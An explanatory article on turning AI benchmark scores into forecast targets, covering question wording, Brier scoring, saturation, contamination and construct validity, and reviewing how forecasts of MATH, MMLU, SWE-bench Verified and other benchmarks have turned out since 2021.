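# Building evaluation datasets as targets for forecasts of AI progress

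## How a benchmark score becomes something to forecast

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a way of grading the responses, that researchers use to compare systems. People who forecast AI progress predict what score the best system will reach on a benchmark by a given date, then compare the prediction with the actual score. They have done this for benchmarks including MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test that ranges from school subjects to law and medicine.

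Forecasts about AI differ from forecasts made by AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, describes a language model system that predicts world events and reports its results on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. A prediction of next year's best score on ForecastBench would be a forecast about AI progress, but how the system makes its own predictions is a separate subject.

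### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark stands in for something that nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts a response as correct only if it agrees with the reference answer.

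A forecaster needs to distinguish the parts of a benchmark. Each problem, with its means of grading, is an *item*. The reference answers form the *answer key*; for a programming item, the key is usually a set of tests that the submitted code must pass. The *evaluation protocol* specifies the prompt, the tools and software around the model, the number of attempts and the computing budget. The *score* is, in most cases, the percentage of items that the system gets right.

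A benchmark score depends on the evaluation protocol, which newcomers tend to overlook. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of solving each item on any one attempt, and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per item, it scores about 50%. If the protocol allows four attempts and counts an item as solved when any of them succeeds, it scores about 94% on the same items.

### From a score to a question

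A score alone is not yet something to forecast. Take an imaginary benchmark called Retort, which consists of 400 chemistry problems and on which the best system today scores 52%. "How good will AI get at Retort?" has no answer that two people could check. A usable version might run like this:

> What will be the highest score on Retort, version 1, of any AI system released to the public on or before 31 December 2027? Each system has one attempt per problem and no internet access. The answer is the highest such score on the maintainers' results page at noon UTC on 31 January 2028.

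The wording adds a date, a description of the eligible systems, and a *resolution rule* for determining the answer from what happened. Each addition prevents a dispute. Without the clause about public release, a company could announce a score for a model that nobody outside the company can examine, and forecasters would disagree about whether it counts. Without the extra month, a system released on 30 December might miss the deadline because nobody had yet run the test. Forecasters sometimes check a question by imagining that they put it to a clairvoyant. If she would have to ask what they meant, the wording needs more work.

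These parts make the Retort score a *forecast target*, a quantity whose future value people can predict. The *state of the art* is the best score that any eligible system has reached by a given date, so the question above is about the state of the art at the end of 2027.

### Stating the forecast and scoring it

A single number ("74%") is a poor forecast, because it doesn't convey how sure the forecaster is. The better form is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of probability over the possible outcomes. Here are two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, on the Retort question:

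| Best score on Retort | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 3% | 25% |
| 60% to under 70% | 7% | 35% |
| 70% to under 80% | 35% | 25% |
| 80% to under 90% | 40% | 10% |
| 90% or more | 15% | 5% |

Adding up the last three rows gives each forecaster's probability that the best score will be at least 70%. Ana's is 90% and Ben's is 40%. Suppose the best score turns out to be 74%, so the event happens.

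The usual way to grade such forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried that weather forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather and announce whatever scored best. In its modern form for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Ana's cost is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and Ben's is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. Had the best system stopped at 68%, Ana would have paid 0.81 and Ben 0.16. A forecaster who always answers 50% pays 0.25 whatever happens.

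Squaring the error addresses Brier's worry. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *b* but announces *p*. Her expected penalty is *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*). The last term comes from her own uncertainty, and her announcement doesn't affect it. The first term is zero only when *p* = *b*, so she minimizes her expected penalty by announcing what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 when she announces 70% and 0.30 when she announces 100%.

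A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, while forecasting the actual frequency of rain (30%) every time would have scored 0.42. (His original formula adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice the modern ones.) For a benchmark, the obvious comparison is a forecast anyone could make by extending the trend in past scores.

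The choice of threshold can also favor one forecaster. Ana does much better than Ben at 70%, but she also gave a 55% chance to a score of 80% or more, which didn't happen. If we grade both forecasters at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, Ana's average penalty is about 0.08 and Ben's is about 0.11, a much smaller gap. This is also only one benchmark in one year. Ben gave a 40% chance to a score of 70% or more, and events with that probability happen often, so it takes many settled questions to distinguish skill from luck.

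### Why forecasters want such targets

A benchmark score is a useful forecasting target because it is numerical, dated and hard to dispute afterwards. The question "When will AI reach human level?" has no results page or number to check a forecast against, so people who agree on every fact about a system could still disagree on whether it has reached human level. The phrasing of the question also affects the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that different framings of a single definition can shift survey estimates by ten to fifteen years.

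*Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda by Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), observes that most earlier forecasts were about machine intelligence in general, for which nobody had a metric, and that most had not been very effective. It gives chess as an exception. In the first edition of their AI textbook, in 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess, unlike general intelligence, had a widely accepted numerical rating with decades of data. One success is weak evidence that numerical targets make forecasts accurate, but it does show that they allow anybody to check a forecast.

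To draw up the agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then rate the ideas that emerged. They invited 32 experts; 15 answered, and 12 went on to rate research questions from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. "What questions/targets matter for practical, near-term decision making?" was rated 4.48 for importance, against an average of 3.83. How to assess the quality of a benchmark's signal was rated 4.2. The broadest question, which forecasting targets are the most important, has no rating because the organisers left it off the form by mistake. Only seven to eleven people rated most items, so small differences in the ratings mean little, but the concerns have lasted. According to the agenda, targets should be possible to judge objectively and without ambiguity, have a fair chance of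 being reached soon, and carry some signal of progress useful to decision makers. One suggested experiment was to use the sizes of the largest model and the largest cleaned dataset to forecast the score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, on 1 January 2021.

### What can spoil the signal

A clear question can still give forecasters very little information. Several faults can cause this, and Retort can illustrate most of them.

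A benchmark is *saturated* when the leading systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. If the five best systems all score between 94% and 95% on Retort, at most four problems out of 400 separate them, and chance alone could account for that. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined. They distinguish it from stagnation, where the top systems are equally hard to tell apart but score well below the maximum. The difference matters to forecasters because a stagnant score can still jump when a new kind of model arrives.

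*Headroom* is the distance between today's best score and the highest score the dataset allows. That maximum may be below 100%, usually because of *key error*, which means that an item has a wrong reference answer, or that its wording or tests make a correct response count as wrong. If 20 of the 400 Retort problems had wrong answers in the key, a flawless chemist would score 95%, and the headroom above today's 52% would be 43 points, not 48. A forecast of 97% would then imply that some system will reproduce some of the key's mistakes.

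A system can do that if it has already seen the answer key. *Contamination* is the exposure of a model to the test items, their answers or close copies before or during the test. If someone posts the Retort problems and their solutions on a public website, the next model may train on that page and recall answers that it could not have worked out. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023, warns alongside its own benchmark questions that if OpenAI had failed to keep test questions out of GPT-4's training data, neither GPT-4's scores nor comparisons of other models with those scores would be a meaningful test of intelligence.

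*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people say it measures. A test can lack it even if every answer in the key is correct. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented any evidence of construct validity.

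### Score, ability and effect

People who quote a benchmark forecast often have something other than the benchmark in mind. "The best Retort score will pass 90% in 2028" is a forecast of a score. "AI systems will be able to solve the problems that working chemists meet" is a forecast of an ability, including the ability to solve problems no one has written down yet. "Drug companies will employ fewer chemists" is a forecast of an effect. These forecasts are easy to confuse, but each can come true while the others fail.

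Contamination, or a protocol that allows more attempts, can raise a score without any gain in ability. Ability can also grow without being measured, once a test has saturated or when nobody runs it on the newest systems. Even a capable system may have little effect for years if it costs too much, regulators forbid its use, or firms are slow to reorganise their work around it.

Forecasts of when AI will gain an ability can differ widely from forecasts of when that ability will have its full effect. Sarma and colleagues, in a report for the research organisation RAND that was largely drafted by language models and checked by people, cite a large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median answer for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires that the economy put such machines to use, it was 2116, 69 years later.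 Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions and targets account for much of the apparent disagreement about timelines, though a good deal remains when people use the same definition and look at the same data.

The 2020 Delphi study asked its experts about this choice fairly directly. Whether to focus on the capabilities of AI systems or on their impact scored 3.42 for importance on a five-point scale, and whether to measure tasks or abilities scored 3.22, both below average. The ratings for both were among the most scattered in the study, with standard deviations of about 1.5, so some experts evidently thought the questions important and others thought them hardly worth asking.

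The easiest questions to settle are rarely the ones people most want answered. *AI safety forecasting questions* contains both kinds. One is how much the best MMLU score will rise between 2023 and the end of 2027, which anyone with a reliable table of results could settle. Another is what fraction of labour AI will automate by 2028, 2035 and later dates. To make that question answerable, the collection had to define automation as the fall in the human hours needed to produce the same outputs as in 2023, or close substitutes, and it acknowledges that settling the question might take a small research project. It gives the MMLU question one star out of three for importance and the labour question three.

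## How forecasts of public benchmarks have turned out

### The Hypermind contest

A year after Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested forecasting a benchmark score, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid people to forecast scores on four benchmarks. The group opened its contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform whose regular forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Contestants predicted the state-of-the-art score on each benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, split across the four dates, with more money for the later ones.

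The benchmarks included MATH, MMLU, Adversarial CIFAR-10 and Something Something v2. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how well an image classifier labels pictures altered to fool it, and Something Something v2 tests the recognition of actions in short videos. Steinhardt's group had built MATH. When they released it, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what models could do, and Steinhardt had been somewhat worried about that too. In August 2021 the best score on MATH was 6.9%.

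The contestants forecast a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, and it rose to 67.5%. Progress was somewhat faster than they had forecast on the video benchmark and somewhat slower on adversarial CIFAR-10.

Contestants could express uncertainty by giving probability distributions, but they put very little probability on surprising results. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the combined forecasts.

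The forecast for MATH missed by so much partly because of a coincidence. Minerva, the language model that scored 50.3%, came out on 30 June 2022, the day the question settled. The previous best score was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if Steinhardt had picked 29 June instead. An earlier date would not have made the later forecasts accurate, though. In 2021 the contestants had predicted scores of 21% for June 2023, 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025, and Minerva nearly reached the 2025 figure three years early.

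Steinhardt found the 52% forecast surprisingly high when he first saw it. He suspected that most machine learning researchers would have predicted a lower figure, but nobody had collected their forecasts in advance, and he was relying mostly on conversations.

### The second year, and the rounds after it

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* places at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. His median forecast was slightly too high on MATH and somewhat too low on MMLU, but both results were well within the range he expected. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had very similar distributions on the same day and did slightly better.

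Hypermind's forecasters did worse, although their question stayed open a month longer. In July their median for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt publicly pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. The forecasters did not raise their forecast enough, and the result was again well outside their range. On MATH, their range was narrower than Steinhardt's but still contained the result.

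Steinhardt also compared these forecasts with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the tournament between June and October 2022, according to its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records on questions of all kinds. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal in first place, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and finally Hypermind. The ranking is based on only two benchmarks and on forecasts made at different times. The tournament had no questions about 2023, so he compared its forecasts for 2024 with Metaculus's forecasts for that year.

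Actual results have since replaced that stand-in, and they support his view of the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the outcomes that occurred on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long passages), while the superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. AI systems also performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

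The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They were also about as accurate as the experts across the 38 questions that had been resolved. Neither superforecasters nor experts individually beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities, but AI benchmark results are not slow-moving.

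Steinhardt's group seems never to have published a scoring of the last two rounds of the Hypermind contest. This hardly matters for MATH, because the 69.6% reached by June 2023 was already above the original forecasts for both 2024 and 2025, and a best score can't fall. A separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, whereas the contestants had forecast 52% for six months later. The Metaculus question closest to the contest's own, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), closed in June 2025 and still had no official answer that October.

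### The AI Digest survey for 2025

By the end of 2024 forecasters had several years of fast progress to learn from, and one large survey suggests that some of them had learned. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe how AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Respondents predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, along with several quantities outside the laboratory. The research organisation Epoch AI later analysed the results with the survey's organisers:

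| Target | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

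RE-Bench is scored on its own scale, where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of an expert's solution. On the other four benchmarks, the median forecasts missed by about 10 percentage points on average. Forecasts that repeated the starting scores would have missed by 40.

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and reported a score of about 24% on FrontierMath. Binksmith and colleagues note that this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among earlier respondents. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast from before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median from after it was about 10 points too high. The leaderboard figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*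 imply that about a third of the ranked forecasters had answered before the o3 announcement. The 40% in the table therefore pools forecasts that were far too low with those of a larger group that were somewhat too high.

Forecasts were least accurate for Cybench, where they missed by 20 points. Some respondents expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers invites scrutiny. Others, arguing that the tasks were hard, didn't extrapolate the trend. The survey also gave respondents an outdated best score of 35%. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1, but the organisers didn't know this at the time. If respondents simply added their expected gain to the score they were shown, this 10-point error would account for about half of the miss.

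On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the respondents' forecasts were too high. They had sensible reasons for optimism: reasoning models suit programming, companies work hard to raise this particular score, and benchmarks often saturate soon after scores begin to climb. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, also forecast too high a score. It predicted 85% for the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had capped scores near 80%, because separate analyses put the benchmark's error rate between 5% and 10%, and the models in its own runs had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

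The miss on revenue was much larger than these. The three companies' combined revenue reached $30.4 billion, nearly twice the forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 rather than December. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion when the year began. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

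Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the survey, had the same trouble. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark and far too pessimistic about revenue, which she had forecast at about $17 billion. She remarked that people are usually believed to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating usefulness.

The 2021 and 2025 forecasters were quite different groups, so the improvement between those years may not mean that forecasters got better at predicting benchmarks. AI Digest found its 2025 respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030. A group like that will do well in a year of fast progress even if nobody in it has learned anything. However, respondents who expected such machines later predicted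 the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected them earlier. This is some evidence against that explanation, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In November and December 2025, it asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems that its makers keep updating. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that, after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute therefore treats the answer to the 2026 question as at least 33%, although newer sets of problems could prove harder.

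The forecast error looks smaller in problems than in percentages. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. Each problem is therefore worth nearly seven percentage points. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel answered, the four best models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than they had collectively. Still, it solved four more than any one of them had, so the forecast was wrong by any reasonable standard.

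A similar timing problem affects forecasts of METR's time horizon. METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best figure when the survey began, on 20 April, was 1.5 hours. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, when the survey was nearly over, so some people had answered before this major result and others could have answered after it.

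In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's time horizon at 50% success for the end of the year. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent progress might have been faster than the trend. By early March she thought that was clearly too low.

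In August, she published an interim assessment of ten other predictions in Planned Obsolescence (2026), about tasks such as planning a wedding, making a short film and solving the hardest Olympiad problem. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while logistics and video were roughly on track. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She cautioned that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI systems, a caution that applies to any forecast target.

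Extending a trend line gave a reasonably good forecast of progress on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published in October 2025, used this method to estimate that AI systems would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute has since announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, slightly earlier than the central estimate. The panel's superforecasters had expected slower progress. Early in 2026, their median forecast was that AI would beat superforecasters by 2028. That forecast may still prove right, because matching superforecasters is easier than beating them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected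 in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* to the description of the panel survey's results as bullish.

AI Digest closed its survey for 2026 on 25 January, and its questions run to the end of the year.

### Why the forecasts missed

The largest forecasting errors came on tests where models still scored very low. The best score on MATH was 6.9% in 2021, when researchers had tried little beyond a specially trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 prompted with a few worked examples. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 24% within two months of the test's release. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reports a best score of 0% on the hard problems in the benchmark it introduced.

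Some simple mathematics shows why forecasts from such a low start ought to be very uncertain. Suppose that a model's ability is a number *x*, and that its score is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Suppose a benchmark score follows a logistic curve as ability grows, rising slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Suppose also that a forecaster expects ability to grow by between 0.5 and 3 units next year. A score that starts at 7% could then end anywhere from 11% to 60%, while one that starts at 90% would end between 94% and 99%. Real benchmarks don't follow the curve exactly, but a forecaster who predicts that a score of 7% will rise to between 10% and 20% next year is claiming to know the growth in ability very precisely.

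A low starting score doesn't explain all the forecast errors. Forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, which started at 44%, and Cybench, which started at 35%, or more accurately 45%. Nor is a low score a reason to shift a forecast up or down. It is a reason to use a wide distribution, which on MATH would have given reasonable probability to the 50.3% result.

The 2022 distributions were clearly too narrow. Even in the tournament, superforecasters in the first round gave only a 5% chance that MATH would exceed 55% in 2024, apparently because they had overlooked Minerva. The pattern was different in the 2025 survey, where Epoch AI counted how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result. Ideally, the share would be 80%. It was 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench, but only 58% for revenue.

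Those figures are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Each is based on more than a hundred intervals, all for the same result. Nearly everybody would have looked well calibrated if Cybench had finished at 62%, and overconfident if it had finished at 100%. Five benchmarks in one year therefore provide at most five tests of calibration, however many people take part.

The misses in 2022 were partly blamed on Hypermind's software, which limited how widely contestants could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, a strong forecaster who took part and later helped to organise the AI Digest survey, complained about the limit in his notes at the time. Afterwards he estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen within his 90% interval without the limit. For MATH, he thought it 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without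 it.

Steinhardt happened to have a better check on this explanation. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to forecast MATH performance in 2026 using software that imposed no such limit. Minerva's 50.3%, reached in 2022, was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast. The interface may therefore explain part of the MMLU miss, but very little of the MATH miss.

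Out-of-date information probably explains more. People who forecast MATH just before Minerva knew of a much lower top score than people who forecast it just after, and the same is true of FrontierMath and o3. Steinhardt's good result in the second year came from forecasts he made two and a half weeks after Minerva. The whole record suggests only that forecasters do tolerably well over the next year when they know the latest score, and badly when a new method arrives after they have answered.

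There are too few cases to be sure even of that. The forecasts above cover about a dozen tests, and scores on them did not rise independently. Hypermind, Metaculus and the tournament all asked about MATH and MMLU, so the results of Minerva and GPT-4 largely determined how accurate all three were. Reasoning models raised scores on several of the 2025 benchmarks together. There may have been three or four separate surprises since 2021, nearly all in language models. The errors were less one-sided on an older and broader set of questions. Open Philanthropy (2023), a review of Metaculus forecasts about AI, cites an analysis of 64 settled questions from 2021 that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

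Some of the error also came from the targets themselves, because a best published score covers only models that somebody has tested and published results for. For RE-Bench in 2025, the final figure came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have done better if anyone had tested them. The Cybench figure came from Anthropic, which ran 39 of the 40 tasks. On FrontierMath, respondents who saw o3's 24% started from OpenAI's own measurement, but the final result was based on Epoch AI's measurements, and Epoch's best figure for o3 was nearer 19%.

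These differences are too small to explain the misses on MATH or Cybench, but large enough to determine whether a forecast looks good. Epoch AI's analysis first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3%, and a later correction to 72.6% doubled the median forecaster's error. OSWorld's maintainers had also altered most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year being forecast.

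## Why a public benchmark can be a poor forecast target

The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey predicted the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 almost exactly. Whether that forecaster also foresaw how good AI would be at mathematics is a separate matter, and it depends on what made the score rise. The case against using a well-known public benchmark as a forecast target goes like this:

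1. A good target moves when the ability of interest moves, and for few other reasons.
2. Scores on well-known benchmarks also move because developers tune their models for them and choose which results to publish.
3. Near the maximum, scores stop moving even if the ability keeps growing.
4. Someone who forecasts the score may therefore learn little about the ability.

The argument assumes that the forecaster cares about the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Someone who only wants to practise forecasting, or to find out who is good at it, can use any number that is hard to predict and easy to check. For everyone else the problem is one of degree, because no score depends on ability alone. A five-point gain from tuning hardly matters to a forecast that a score will rise from 10% to 60%, but it could account for all of a rise from 75% to 80%.

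### Tuning and selective reporting

Developers work to raise their benchmark scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), which reviews about 100 publications on the faults of benchmarks, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. It is harder to find out how much of such a gain is specific to the test.

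One way is to look for scores that are out of line with a model's other scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted a single ability figure to each of 179 models, using their scores on 38 benchmarks, and then checked which scores the figure predicted badly. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

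Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the companies optimize their models for different things. It is even weaker evidence of tuning in any objectionable sense. A company that sells programming tools will train its models to program, and the models' scores on programming tests will rise because they have become better at it.

Developers can also fit the software around a model to a particular test. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model scored 33% with Epoch AI's software, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% for the same model with another package, Agentless. Better software helps users too, but Brand and Denain warn that software optimized for this benchmark may not do as well on real code.

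*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites work by Singh and colleagues showing that selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Suppose a company has ten equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. If the company publishes only the best score, it will be about three points too high on average.

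Only the highest score counts in a forecast of the state of the art. Hiding poor results therefore doesn't affect the forecast, but a company's silence about its best model does, as does a decision to stop running the test.

### Scores near the maximum

Ho and colleagues use the logistic curve from the previous section, but replace *x* with *α*(*C* − *D*), where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. The slope is steep when the tasks are about equally hard. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

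At a score of *s*, the score rises with ability at a rate of *α* × *s* × (1 − *s*), where *α* is the benchmark's slope. The product *s* × (1 − *s*) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so a small gain in ability raises the score about five times as much at 50% as at 95%. A gain in ability that raises the score on one benchmark from 50% to 73% raises it from 95% to only 98% on another with the same slope. Someone who saw only the second benchmark might conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

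The problem of saturation is hard to dispute, but how much it matters depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, lasted unusually long, but it is now saturated too, according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). A forecaster can mostly ignore the ceiling when predicting next year's score on a benchmark now at 30%, but probably not when predicting the score five years from now.

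### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, has had nearly all of these problems. Each task gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and the project's code as it stood before somebody fixed the bug. The model has to write the fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of those tests failed before the human fix and should now pass. The others passed before and should still pass, which shows that the model hasn't broken anything else.

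When Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in October 2023, the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks. In August 2024 OpenAI published a cleaned-up version, described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). A group of 93 programmers had examined 1,699 of the original tasks, and three of them had checked each task. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. It then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, and its GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of those.

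A chart of those two scores would show a seventeenfold rise in ten months, but part of that rise came from changing the tasks. GPT-4o had scored only 16% on the original SWE-bench, so the new tasks doubled its score without any change in the model. The new set was easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original had understated what models could do.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests import a function named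 get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers one problem, but the tests check that three are fixed.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. These were tasks that a strong model kept failing, and bad tests are one reason a strong model keeps failing, so the audited group probably had a much higher share of bad tasks than the benchmark as a whole. 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share may be somewhat higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, at least one reasonable fix must pass their tests, but other reasonable fixes may still fail. If 5% of the unaudited tasks have serious faults, the total is about 100 bad tasks, or 20% of the benchmark.

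Even 16% is well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated for the whole benchmark eight months earlier. They had examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Part of the disagreement is probably about how much a programmer should infer from a vague report.

OpenAI also found that recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so this doesn't prove that the gain was spurious, but nobody could safely treat a six-point rise at that level as a gain in programming ability. Models had collectively solved 87% of the benchmark, which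 was one of Epoch AI's reasons for doubting that faulty tasks had capped the scores. Memorization weakens that argument, because a model can pass an unfair test if it remembers what the test requires.

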